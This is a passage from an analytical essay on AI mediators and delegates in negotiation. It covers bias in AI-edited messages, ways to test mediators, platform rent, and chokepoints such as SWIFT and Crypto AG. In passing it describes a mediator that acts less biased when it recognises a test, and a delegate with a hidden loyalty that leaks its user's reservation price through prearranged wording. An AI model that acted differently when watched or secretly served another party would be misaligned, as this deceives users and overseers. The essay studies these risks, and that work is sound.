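Summaries and edits can also shift opinions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts or draft new ones from people's arguments. Although told to preserve each writer's voice and meaning, the models tilted the texts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. A mediator that rewrites each side's messages before passing them on does much the same job, though the study did not involve negotiators.

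A small tilt can grow as people respond to each other's edited posts. In a simplified version of the paper's model, everyone gives weight *s* to their original opinion and the rest to what they hear from others. The AI moves every message a fraction *a* of the way towards its own position. The final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

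If *s* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.05, the multiplier is about 3.3, so an edit that moves the average message by 2 points eventually moves average opinion by almost 7. In simulations on real social networks, the multiplier reached 8.9. A long negotiation through an AI mediator creates a similar feedback loop because each side responds to the edited version of what the other wrote. But negotiators can object to a bad paraphrase, and they usually hold firmer views than the people in this example.

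### How to test a mediator

The parties could run the same dispute twice, exchanging their names the second time. If the mediator gives Arden 60% of the fish in the first run, it should give Calder 60% in the second, when Calder's name is attached to Arden's facts. If it doesn't, it favours one of the states.

This test cannot detect a preference for a type of state. A mediator that bases every quota on past catches will favour whichever state has the large fleet, so it passes the test while helping Arden in every real negotiation. If only the names are exchanged, the mediator may still identify Arden from its coastline and ships. It may also show less bias if it recognises that the dispute is a test. Detecting a small bias takes many cases. If a mediator sided with Arden in 55% of evenly balanced disputes, the parties would need about 800 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.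 Three states that sign a treaty every few years would have too few real disputes and would have to rely on invented ones.

Comparing rival mediators is easier. If two of them propose an equal split and the third proposes 60–20–20, the parties know which proposal to question. But agreement between mediators is weak evidence that they are impartial. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested came from five families, yet they had broadly similar biases, possibly because they were trained on much the same internet text. Using another model as the judge can repeat the problem, since a judge with the same bias as the mediator would miss it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which used language models both to mediate and to label people's emotions, warns that such models may reflect an overly Western view.

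Asking an AI mediator for its opinion is not a reliable way to predict how it will slant its edits. Models that expressed positive views of atheism still tended to edit posts against it.

Publishing the mediator's instructions can expose a slant that someone wrote into them. The social network X has published the instructions for a feature that uses the model Grok to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran these instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often. The researchers then removed one instruction at a time, and the gap stopped being statistically significant only when they removed a line that asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives.

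This is probably the best demonstration that outsiders can trace a bias to its source, but it worked only because the source was in the instructions. Published instructions do not reveal what a model learned in training, and in the 2025 experiments training raised persuasiveness more than instructions did. Nor do they show whether the operator always follows them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who announces a rule but can sometimes replace the official message with one of its choice. Suppose Calder's mediator publishes the three-in-seven rule, but its owner secretly overrides it one time in five and recommends the deal whether or not it is good. Calder would then sign 68 of the 100 deals, only 30 of them good, and lose 80 million dollars. Secure hardware that proves which instructions the mediator used would prevent these secret overrides. But even without overrides,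 Calder gained nothing under the three-in-seven rule, despite knowing it.

Each side could instead have its own adviser check what the mediator recommends. This fits Kydd's argument, because an adviser that openly favours Calder is believable when it tells Calder to settle. AI delegates could also do this job. Suppose Calder's adviser catches half of the bad deals and never rejects a good one. Of the 60 deals the mediator recommends, Calder now signs 30 good ones and 15 bad ones, and earns 150 million.

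But if the mediator knows how good the adviser is, it can adapt by recommending six in seven of the bad deals instead of three in seven. The adviser then catches 30 of the 60 bad deals recommended, the other 30 get through, and Calder again earns nothing. The adviser guarantees Calder a gain only if it catches more than four in seven bad deals, because then even a mediator that recommended every deal could not get enough bad ones through to erase Calder's gain. An adviser that caught 80% would earn Calder at least 160 million. The poorest party is the most likely to have a weak adviser, which may do little more than make that party feel safer.

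Even a strong adviser can examine only what it receives. It could check the three cod forecasts the mediator showed Calder and find nothing wrong with them. To learn about the other nine, it would need its own source of forecasts, or a rule requiring the mediator to give every party the same evidence and list what it left out. Calder should also be free to talk to Arden and Borey directly, because that is the simplest way to discover that the mediator has told them different things.

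Forethought has no complete solution to this problem. It says fully automated arbitration would need more neutrality than anyone can achieve today, and suggests starting with low-stakes disputes. A mediator's record in small disputes would be useful evidence, but it would not show how the mediator behaves when its owner cares about the result.

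## Who owns the systems through which others coordinate

The owner of an AI mediator can profit from it even if its summaries are unbiased. Suppose Arden runs the only online market where AI delegates from Borey and Calder can find fish buyers, sign contracts and settle disputes. The market is coordination infrastructure, a shared system through which people make and keep agreements. Arden can charge the delegates a fee, read what they send each other, and exclude anyone it likes.

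### What an owner can charge

If a deal is worth 100 dollars to the buyer and seller together on Arden's market and 70 elsewhere, Arden can charge them up to 30 dollars, because at any higher fee they would do better elsewhere. If a rival opens a market with no fees where the same deal is worth 95 dollars, Arden can charge at most 5.

Real rivals have costs. If the rival has to recover 3 dollars on each deal, its users keep 92, so Arden can charge 8. If users would also spend 10 dollars a deal on moving their records and retraining their delegates, Arden can charge 18. If Arden's own cost is also 3 dollars a deal, the other 15 is rent, which is income from controlling something others need, beyond the cost of supplying it.

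Network effects, which make a system more valuable as more people use it, protect Arden even better. Suppose 100 firms use its market, and each pays 25 per deal and keeps 75. On a free rival market, a deal would be worth 95 if all 100 firms moved there, and proportionally less if fewer did, because each firm would find fewer partners. A firm that moved alone would have nobody to trade with, and at least 79 would have to move together for each to keep more than 75.

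An AI facilitator could collect promises and move everyone on the same day once 79 firms had signed. A simpler option would be for each firm's delegate to offer the same fish on both markets at once, so no firm would have to wait for the others. Arden therefore has a reason to ban delegates it doesn't control.

The company that supplies the delegates can also charge both sides. If Arden and Calder each pay $3 million for a better delegate and the improvements cancel out, they divide the cannery's earnings as before and the supplier collects $6 million. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, makes a similar point about AI arms races in courts, academic journals and politics, where the AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. Competition between suppliers limits what they can charge, just as a rival market limits Arden's fee.

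### Reading messages and shutting users out

An owner that reads its users' messages can charge them more. Suppose half of all deals are worth 30 dollars more on Arden's market than elsewhere, and the other half only 10 dollars more. Leaving costs aside, Arden's most profitable single fee is 30 dollars, which drives away half the deals and earns an average of 15 dollars across all of them. If Arden can tell the deals apart, it can charge 30 dollars for some and 10 for the rest, earning an average of 20, and its users then gain nothing from the market. Arden could also use the messages outside the market, for example to learn Calder's reservation price before the next quota talks.

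The power to shut users out can be worth far more than 30 dollars a deal, because that limit assumes users have time to leave. Calder may have closed its old trading offices years ago. If Arden shuts it out overnight, Calder's deals might be worth only 20 dollars each until the offices reopen, so it would give up as much as 80 dollars a deal to stay during those months. Charging a high fee is merely hard bargaining if Calder has time to leave, but threatening to cut it off overnight unless it votes with Arden is coercion.

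### Hubs that nobody planned as weapons

States can use this power even when private companies own the system. The best-known account is *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Businesses tend to join whichever network already has the most members, so money and information flow through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect).

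The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019, the United States had such laws and agencies for international payments. It could collect huge amounts of data from its internet companies, but it had few legal means of making them cut other countries off, and it thought an open internet served its interests.

Other scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected global networks to develop more hubs and become more equal. The internet's history instead supports Farrell and Newman. Its designers wanted a network with no centre, but about 300 cables came to carry 97% of traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies came to handle a huge share of the world's data.

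### SWIFT

Banks use a messaging service called SWIFT to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They ran it as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

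In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found it hard to resist because it kept a copy of them in Virginia. It supplied the data secretly until the *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006. European governments protested in public, but most quietly accepted the arrangement as long as Washington shared what it found.

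In 2012, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, under American pressure and because of its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. When the United States abandoned that deal in 2018, the EU wanted the banks to stay connected. SWIFT disconnected the main ones anyway after the United States threatened it with sanctions.

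Joint ownership therefore protected the banks from each other but not from governments. It also did not protect Iran, which had no say in either decision.

Cutting others off from a system works best when they can't replace it quickly and losing it hurts them much more than it hurts whoever cuts them off. After Western governments threatened to disconnect Russia from SWIFT, the interbank messaging system, in 2014, Russia began building its own. The EU disconnected several Russian banks in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but at first spared some that handled payments for the energy Europe still needed. Farrell and Newman warn that overusing a hub drives others to build alternatives, and that the United States would lose most if its European allies did so.

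### A cipher company with secret owners

Unlike SWIFT's members, the governments that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG did not know who owned it. The CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970, as the *Washington Post* revealed in 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history. Crypto AG sold machines with deliberate weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the messages. Over the years it sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan, and the two agencies divided the profits.

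The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected it of ties to the West. The scheme mostly exposed states that could not make good cipher machines themselves. Iran was suspicious enough to arrest one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and hold him for nine months, but it resumed buying the machines soon afterwards. The CIA continued to own the company until 2018.

An AI delegate with a hidden loyalty could betray its user in the same way, for example by using prearranged wording to hint at Calder's reservation price. Such a loyalty might be harder to expose than a weak cipher, since nobody can yet reliably search a large model for one. Calder would have no more reason to trust a provider for being based in a neutral country than Iran had to trust its cipher supplier for being Swiss.

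### Ukraine in March 2025

The United States cut off Ukraine openly. After a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, it paused military aid, and on 5 March it confirmed that it had stopped sharing intelligence. Two days later, the American satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplied commercial images. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the aid and the intelligence.

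Whether this was coercion depends on the baseline. The halt looks much more like a threat than a withdrawn favour, although the United States could say that it owed Ukraine nothing. Ukraine had planned its defence around American intelligence for three years, so the sudden halt left it worse off than if it had spent those years building or buying an alternative. The United States also stopped the supply to change Ukraine's position in the peace talks, and would presumably have continued it otherwise.

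During the pause, Russia retook much of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Russian troops were already advancing there, so it is unclear how much the lost intelligence mattered. Ukraine has since turned more to Europe. In January 2026, President Macron claimed that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence.

### Which agents may enter the shop

Amazon runs a market much like Arden's. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon said that the agent accessed customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent can ignore adverts. Amazon has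 its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' websites.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. Meanwhile, eBay changed its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has approved the agent.

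Both sides have a reasonable complaint. A shop needs to know whether a visitor is a person or a program, if only to stop fraud, and Comet's agent could have identified itself. But once agents identify themselves, Amazon can easily block all of them except its own. A better rule might require agents to identify themselves and dominant marketplaces to admit any agent that meets published security standards.

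### Suppliers that cut off their customers

AI companies can also cut off customers that become competitors. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude models, with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. In August, it withdrew OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI said testing rival models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for that purpose. In September, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever they operated, citing the risk that those countries' governments could make the companies hand over data.

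These customers could turn to other good models, so they lost less than Iran's banks did. A supplier with no close rival could demand much more by threatening to cut customers off.

In June 2026, the US government overruled the owner when it ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a trick that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

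The government's case is harder to judge because the government said so little. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could refer to safety or to something much broader.

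Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it is legally unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when its model replies to a prompt from someone abroad. The answer matters for Farrell and Newman's theory because they thought in 2019 that Washington had few legal means of making internet companies cut other countries off. If a model's reply is an export, export law gives Washington that power over AI companies.

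Farrell and Newman have since extended their argument to AI chips. *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) describes other states learning to use the same methods, including China with its controls on rare-earth metals. According to Farrell's summary in *Public Writing*, he and Newman argue in *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026), written with Yeling Tan, that Washington warns its allies against depending on China while looking for ways to exploit those allies' dependence on American technology and finance.

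Europeans disagree about how much this dependence matters. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the order led politicians from several parties to call for European control over AI. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that the United States has no more control over AI models than over the American software that Europeans have used happily for twenty years. It also expects future restrictions to be narrower, because the government seems to have used export controls only as the easiest way to shut the model down for everyone. This is a fair forecast of harm. But although a state that loses its maps can buy others, it may have to stop treaty talks partway through if it loses the AI delegate negotiating for it.

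A supplier could also provide a worse version without cutting anyone off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that American policy is heading towards giving different countries different versions of the same AI systems. A country would notice at once if its delegate stopped working, but it might never notice that the delegate bargained slightly less well than Arden's. Participants in Project Deal likewise did not seem to notice when they had the weaker model.

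### The Pentagon and its supplier

Governments worry about their own suppliers too. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump also told the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Prospect reports.

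In court, the government argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach copies running on classified networks. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation two to one, and the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

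Like Pettit, the majority treats a power as dangerous before anyone has used it. An army that cannot be sure its software will work tomorrow has a serious problem. But any company that updates its own model has much the same power, including the Pentagon's other AI suppliers, so the power alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government could answer that Anthropic, by insisting on conditions, had shown it might use that power. Anthropic could reply that it is easier to plan around a supplier that states its conditions openly than one that keeps quiet.

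The designation also shows that a large enough customer can threaten its supplier. According to Prospect, Anthropic's stand probably won it some new customers, which would have reduced the damage. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might have had to give in.

The court reasoned that Anthropic's influence over its models endangers the Pentagon. American allies that rely on those models could argue by the same logic that Washington's power over Anthropic endangers them.

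### Open standards and the right to leave

Open standards would let delegates from different suppliers talk to each other and use any market that follows them. If Calder's delegate can trade on Arden's market and its rival at the same time, the network effect no longer protects Arden, and competition should push its fee down towards 8 dollars. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) recommends such standards because cloud companies, banks and software platforms can otherwise decide which agents can use the tools and data they need.

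A few companies came to dominate the internet even though it runs on open standards. Such standards make it possible to leave a hub, but they don't create a better alternative.

A right to move data reduces switching costs. In the fishery, it might save users most of the 10 dollars a deal that switching would cost them. The right is harder to apply to an AI delegate that has worked for the same person for years. A file of old conversations may not carry over everything the delegate has learned about what its owner will accept, and many of those conversations contain other people's secrets. A useful right would cover the delegate's memory and instructions in a form that a competitor's model could read, with other parties' confidential information removed.

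### Shared ownership and local copies

Public or joint ownership most directly addresses rent, because owners who are also the users gain little by overcharging themselves. SWIFT's history shows that such owners should also consider where the computers are and whose courts can give orders to the operators. *Programmable Sovereignty* describes every state except the United States and China as dependent on one or both of them for AI, and proposes that these other states set rules for how AI systems behave and back the rules with a small amount of jointly owned computing infrastructure. A small shared reserve could weaken the threat of a cut-off by keeping the most important services running, even if it could not replace everything.

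Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where nobody can remotely switch it off and its developer does not see their messages. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. A slightly weaker delegate should be good enough for most contracts, though it might not be if the other side has the best one.

Sharp and colleagues point out that open-weight models replace one barrier with another, because running them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. The developer may also stop releasing new versions. Even a perfectly independent delegate is of little use if it is barred from the only market with buyers.

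### Agents that answer to their users

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) combines several of these remedies. It distinguishes a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between the parties. Today's big online platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves. If the companies that run them also supply everyone's AI agents, those agents will probably favour the companies' products, collect far more information about each user and make it harder for users to leave.

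Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" instead. These would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in a private encrypted cloud. An advocate could combine feeds from several social networks, or set up a group chat between people who use different messaging services, so nobody would have to persuade all their friends to switch. It could also read an article for its user, decide whether the article was worth the price and, if it wasn't, provably forget what it had read.

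Advocates would need capable open models, affordable public computing power and laws that stop platforms from blocking them. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, that a company selling advocates might later be tempted to exploit its users, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They think AI improves the odds because an advocate can work around a platform's network effects without having to build a rival network.

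Their plan still includes hubs. Agents would need credentials proving that they met minimum standards, and clearing houses would secure their transactions, watch for collusion and help victims of fraud. Kapoor and colleagues do not expect clearing houses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job, while platforms combine many. But SWIFT did only one job, and governments turned it into a tool for surveillance and exclusion. A clearing house that could see every deal, or a registry that could cancel any agent's credentials, could be used for the same purposes. It would be safer to have several of each, in different countries, all required to recognise one another's credentials and to hold a hearing before cancelling an agent's access.

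### What owners need in return

Owners can fairly reply that nobody will build these systems, or keep them secure, without earning something from them. Suppose building and securing Arden's market costs 10 dollars a deal, on top of the 3 for running it, so the fee has to be at least 13. If Arden expected open-access rules to push the fee down to 8, it would never build the market, and every deal would stay at 70. At a fee of 13, users keep 87.

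Risk raises the fee further. If only half of such projects succeed, and the failures cost as much to build, a successful one has to charge 23 dollars a deal, 20 of it to recover building costs. A regulator that looked only at successful projects would mistake some of that fee for rent. Users would still keep 77 dollars a deal, so a fairly high fee can be better for them than no market.

Owners are justified in charging a fee, but not in reading messages to set it or cutting people off at will. For security, they do need to watch for fraud and remove the people who commit it, but they can do both under published rules, with a right of appeal and enough notice for honest users to make other arrangements. An emergency might justify cutting someone off before holding a hearing.

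Open-access rules discourage investment less if they are imposed after a system has had time to recover its costs. In 1997, twenty years after SWIFT carried its first message, the European Commission found that it had a monopoly and had to stop excluding institutions such as the French post office, which wanted to use it for banking. Farrell and Newman report that more institutions then joined and came to depend on it. This was good for SWIFT's finances and for anyone who wanted to send money abroad, but it also made SWIFT more effective as a means of coercion.

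## Does the order of access decide the outcome?

An owner that can put off open-access rules gets time to earn back its costs. It also gets years in which to sign contracts, write standards and choose members while nobody else has comparable tools. Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that cooperative skill makes people better off is about a world where many people have the skill, and it leaves open what happens on the way there. If those early years decide everything, the order of access (the sequence in which firms, states and publics obtain tools of a given quality) matters more than how widely the tools eventually spread. That conclusion needs four premises:

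1. Some actors get good tools well before others.
2. They can turn this lead into better terms, rules that suit them or control over who may join.
3. These gains outlast the lead.
4. Who leads settles whether the terms include everyone else or exploit them.

### Ten years of one cannery

Suppose Arden and Calder build their shared cannery, and it earns 100 million dollars a year for ten years. Without it, each would earn 20 million a year. With equally good AI delegates, they would split the money evenly, but while Arden's delegate is better, Arden gets 65 million a year and Calder gets 35 million. If Arden's advantage lasts one year and the two states renegotiate every year, Calder gets 15 million less in total than it would from an even split, but if the first terms bind for the whole decade, Calder gets 150 million less.

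| Length of each contract | Calder's loss if the edge lasts 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 million | 45 million | 75 million |
| 2 years | 30 million | 60 million | 90 million |
| 5 years | 75 million | 75 million | 75 million |
| 10 years | 150 million | 150 million | 150 million |

Calder loses as much when the other side has a better delegate for one year and signs a five-year contract as when it has one for five years and negotiates every year. Calder can therefore protect itself by insisting on short contracts, even if it can't get a better delegate any sooner.

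Calder can also refuse to sign until it has an equal delegate. If that takes a year, it earns 20 million in the first year and 50 million in each of the other nine, for a total of 470 million, compared with 350 million under the lopsided ten-year contract. To get Calder to sign for ten years immediately, Arden would have to offer 47 million a year, which would reduce Calder's loss from 150 million to 30 million. Calder does better to wait than to sign the lopsided contract if it expects to catch up in less than five years.

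But Calder has to know it is behind, and Project Deal suggests it might not. It also has to be able to afford the wait. If Arden could eliminate the 20 million Calder would earn without the cannery, waiting would pay only if Calder expected to catch up in less than three years.

### Who gets good tools first

Training a leading model costs so much that only a few large technology firms can do it, as Sharp and colleagues point out. Those firms decide who else may use the model, and suppliers often charge more for versions that reason better or answer faster. Dominant companies can also use their private data to build better agents, which attract more users and more data. Falling costs could reduce this advantage by giving nearly everyone an agent good enough for most tasks, but the gap can still be wide on hard tasks. In the July 2026 hacking test, the downloadable Kimi K3 succeeded once in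 ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, though this does not show how long the weaker model would need to catch up.

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with its own staff or a few approved organisations. This can let defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, but the developer chooses who gets access first.

Governments can lengthen a lead with export controls. The American order of June 2026 lasted only 18 days, but a permanent one could keep foreign users from the newest models for years. A country that had already downloaded a model could keep using it but might not be able to get the next one.

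A good AI delegate also requires more than a model. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether one has an agent at all, how good it is and how many one can run. A working agent needs software around the model, connections to data, and people who know how to set it up, so a ministry with a free model can still lack a delegate. Quality includes speed, reliability and temperament as well as intelligence. An aggressive agent may do well in negotiations and badly in customer service. Benchmarks are a poor measure of much of this.

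The number of agents matters even if they are identical. Suppose each search for a foreign buyer finds one offer for a state's fish, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 48 million dollars a year. Calder can afford one search, which yields an average offer of 24 million. Arden runs five and keeps the best offer, which averages 40 million. If these offers are what each state would earn without the cannery, Arden gets an average of 58 million under the Nash formula and Calder gets 42 million. If searches became ten times cheaper, Calder could run ten and Arden fifty, and their best offers would average about 44 and 47 million. Cheaper agents would shrink Arden's advantage in this example, even though it could still run five times as many.

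### Executives with and without ChatGPT

Some of the evidence that one-sided access to AI shifts a deal comes from an experiment by Yadvinder Rana and colleagues (2024) with 120 senior executives. Participants with AI had two and a half hours of training in using a language model for negotiation, then an hour to prepare with it. They tried to anticipate the other side's interests, rehearsed through role-play and worked out answers to likely objections. In the 35-minute negotiation they spoke for themselves and could consult the model only during one three-minute break.

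Rana, who also advises companies on negotiating with AI, discusses the results in *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, a podcast episode from AI meets Negotiation Expertise. Buyers did 48.2% better than sellers when only the buyer had AI, and sellers did 40.6% better than buyers when only the seller had it. If these percentages compare the two sides' gains, the side with AI took nearly 60% of the total. When both sides had AI, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than those of pairs without it, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

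The reason two-sided use helped is less clear. The study recorded more information sharing when both sides had AI, but Rana says on the podcast that the two sides exchanged less, because each had already explored the other's interests while preparing. The 120 executives formed at most 60 pairs, spread over several conditions, and used only ChatGPT. The experiment tested AI as an adviser to human negotiators, and AI delegates that bargain alone may behave differently.

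People with a weaker agent may lose less than people with none. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in simulated retail bargaining, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with one as strong as the seller's. Even 2% can be a large part of the buyer's gain. A buyer who values a $100 item at $110 loses a fifth of that gain by paying $102.

### Rules that suit whoever wrote them

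If earlier access only improves the terms of one contract, the advantage ends with that contract, but rules can last much longer. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, describes a type of game in which both players want to coordinate but disagree about how. The political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

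Suppose Arden and Calder want their catch-monitoring systems to share a data format. If both use Arden's format, Arden gains 60 and Calder 40. If both use Calder's, the gains are reversed. If they use different formats, each gets 20. Either can secure the 60 by installing thousands of sensors first, because the other then gets 40 by following and only 20 by refusing. But if Arden could get 50 on its own, it would ignore Calder's format, which would give it only 40. A head start therefore helps only against someone who needs the agreement, which is one reason a weak state's head start is usually worth less than a strong state's.

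Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about real communications systems in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that when states disagreed about radio and satellites, they were usually choosing among efficient deals, where one state could gain only if another lost, rather than missing a deal that would benefit everyone. Their relative power decided which deal they chose. Where power was very uneven and states disagreed on basic principles, as with broadcasting across borders, they made no common rules. They made rules for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, but these changed as power shifted.

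Krasner's account supports the idea that technological leaders get the rules they want, but gives less support to the idea that they keep them. When the satellite consortium Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had a long lead in the technology, and its company Comsat held 61% of the votes. European governments, which expected to catch up, had insisted on an interim agreement. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member's share of the votes at 40%. Countries without satellites waited longer for rules that protected their interests. Early users took many of the best orbital positions under a first-come, first-served system, and a conference did not agree until 1988 on a plan that reserved at least one position for every country.

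### Joining because staying out has become worse

A leader can also gain by going ahead without the others. Suppose Calder earns 20 million dollars a year from selling fish in Arden and Borey. They then move their trade to a new members-only market with AI matchmaking and cheap arbitration. Calder's income falls to 10 million outside the market, but it could earn 15 million inside, after paying for membership. It joins, which leaves it 5 million better off than if it had stayed out but 5 million worse off than if the market had never existed.

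The figures are the same as when Arden threatened to close the fishing grounds, but nobody has threatened Calder. Arden and Borey would have built the market even if they had wanted nothing from Calder, so this isn't coercion by the test used for the harbour closure. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls the ability to go ahead without another state "go-it-alone power". A state may join an arrangement voluntarily and still lose by it, because those who gain from the arrangement would go ahead without that state. Cafruny (2001) explains in a review that Gruber was attacking the assumption, common to the main theories of international relations, that cooperation benefits everyone who signs.

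Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and NAFTA's history fits his theory only partly. A trade deal between the United States and Canada in the late 1980s prompted Mexico to ask for one of its own, according to Brookings (2016). Condon (2018) explains in *From NAFTA to USMCA* that Canada then proposed three-way talks so that Mexico would not get a better deal and investment would not flow mainly to the United States as the hub of two separate agreements. Canada was at least partly protecting itself against being left out. But Brookings says Mexico wanted to lock in market reforms it had already chosen, so the Mexican government may have seen the agreement as a real improvement.

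Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. An institution can grow because members like it, even if some joined reluctantly.

### What latecomers paid to join the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a case where founders can be compared with latecomers. The founders bargained with each other before it opened in 1995. Later applicants had to satisfy the existing members, and the founding agreement specifies only that they may join "on terms to be agreed".

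In *WTO Accession*, Evenett and Primo Braga (2005) counted how many of 160 kinds of service WTO members had made commitments on. The least developed founding members averaged 20, other developing founders 44 and rich founders 108. Countries that joined later averaged about 104, although most were far from rich. They also had to accept lower tariff ceilings than developing founders did. Ecuador promised to end all subsidies before it joined and never to reintroduce them, giving up a right that other members kept.

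The terms of accession also became more demanding over time. Jones (2009) found that as more countries joined, applicants waited longer, made more commitments on rules and accepted lower tariff ceilings. He suggests that members were learning to bargain harder. *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations* argues that members join the group that handles an application when their own trade interests are at stake, so that they can delay the applicant or extract concessions.

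Strong countries tend to join early and would get good terms anyway, so the worse terms given to later entrants may not be a penalty for lateness. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) helps separate the effects of strength and lateness by comparing eighteen entrants product by product. Entrants with larger markets had to concede more. In ordinary trade rounds, a large market is a strength because a country can trade access to it for something in return. An applicant gets no such exchange, so a large market only gives the members more to ask for.

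Joining late therefore turned one source of bargaining power into a liability. China, for example, had to accept special safeguards that let other members restrict its exports more easily than WTO rules normally allow. The richest entrants still got better terms because they had the most bargaining expertise. Members demanded less of the poorest, so middle-income countries fared worst. A good AI delegate might supply some of the expertise that poorer applicants lack, but it could not change a process in which only the applicant makes concessions.

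Evenett and Primo Braga warn that most latecomers were former planned economies with badly distorted trade, so members may have demanded more of them because there was more to fix. The 2011 comparison partly answers this objection by controlling for how heavily each country had protected each product before joining, but it cannot show what terms the same countries would have got as founders.

Hard terms did not necessarily leave latecomers worse off. In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) used trade data from 1950 to 2006 and found that countries facing the most demanding entry terms gained the most trade, while those that did little or nothing to join gained none. Some governments that accepted demanding terms may have wanted to open their economies anyway. But a critic who counts latecomers' concessions and ignores their trade gains will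 exaggerate the harm to them.

Experiments can separate the effect of AI access from the effect of existing power, which can't be done with historical cases. Project Deal assigned the better model at random, and the people who got it still got better prices. Access to AI therefore has some effect of its own on a single deal, but nobody has tested whether it has a similar effect on rules that last for decades.

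### Why a leader might share

Forethought says matchmaking tools will be of limited value while few people use them. Mediation also needs at least two parties. The leader may also want its counterpart to have a good delegate, because that can make the whole deal more valuable.

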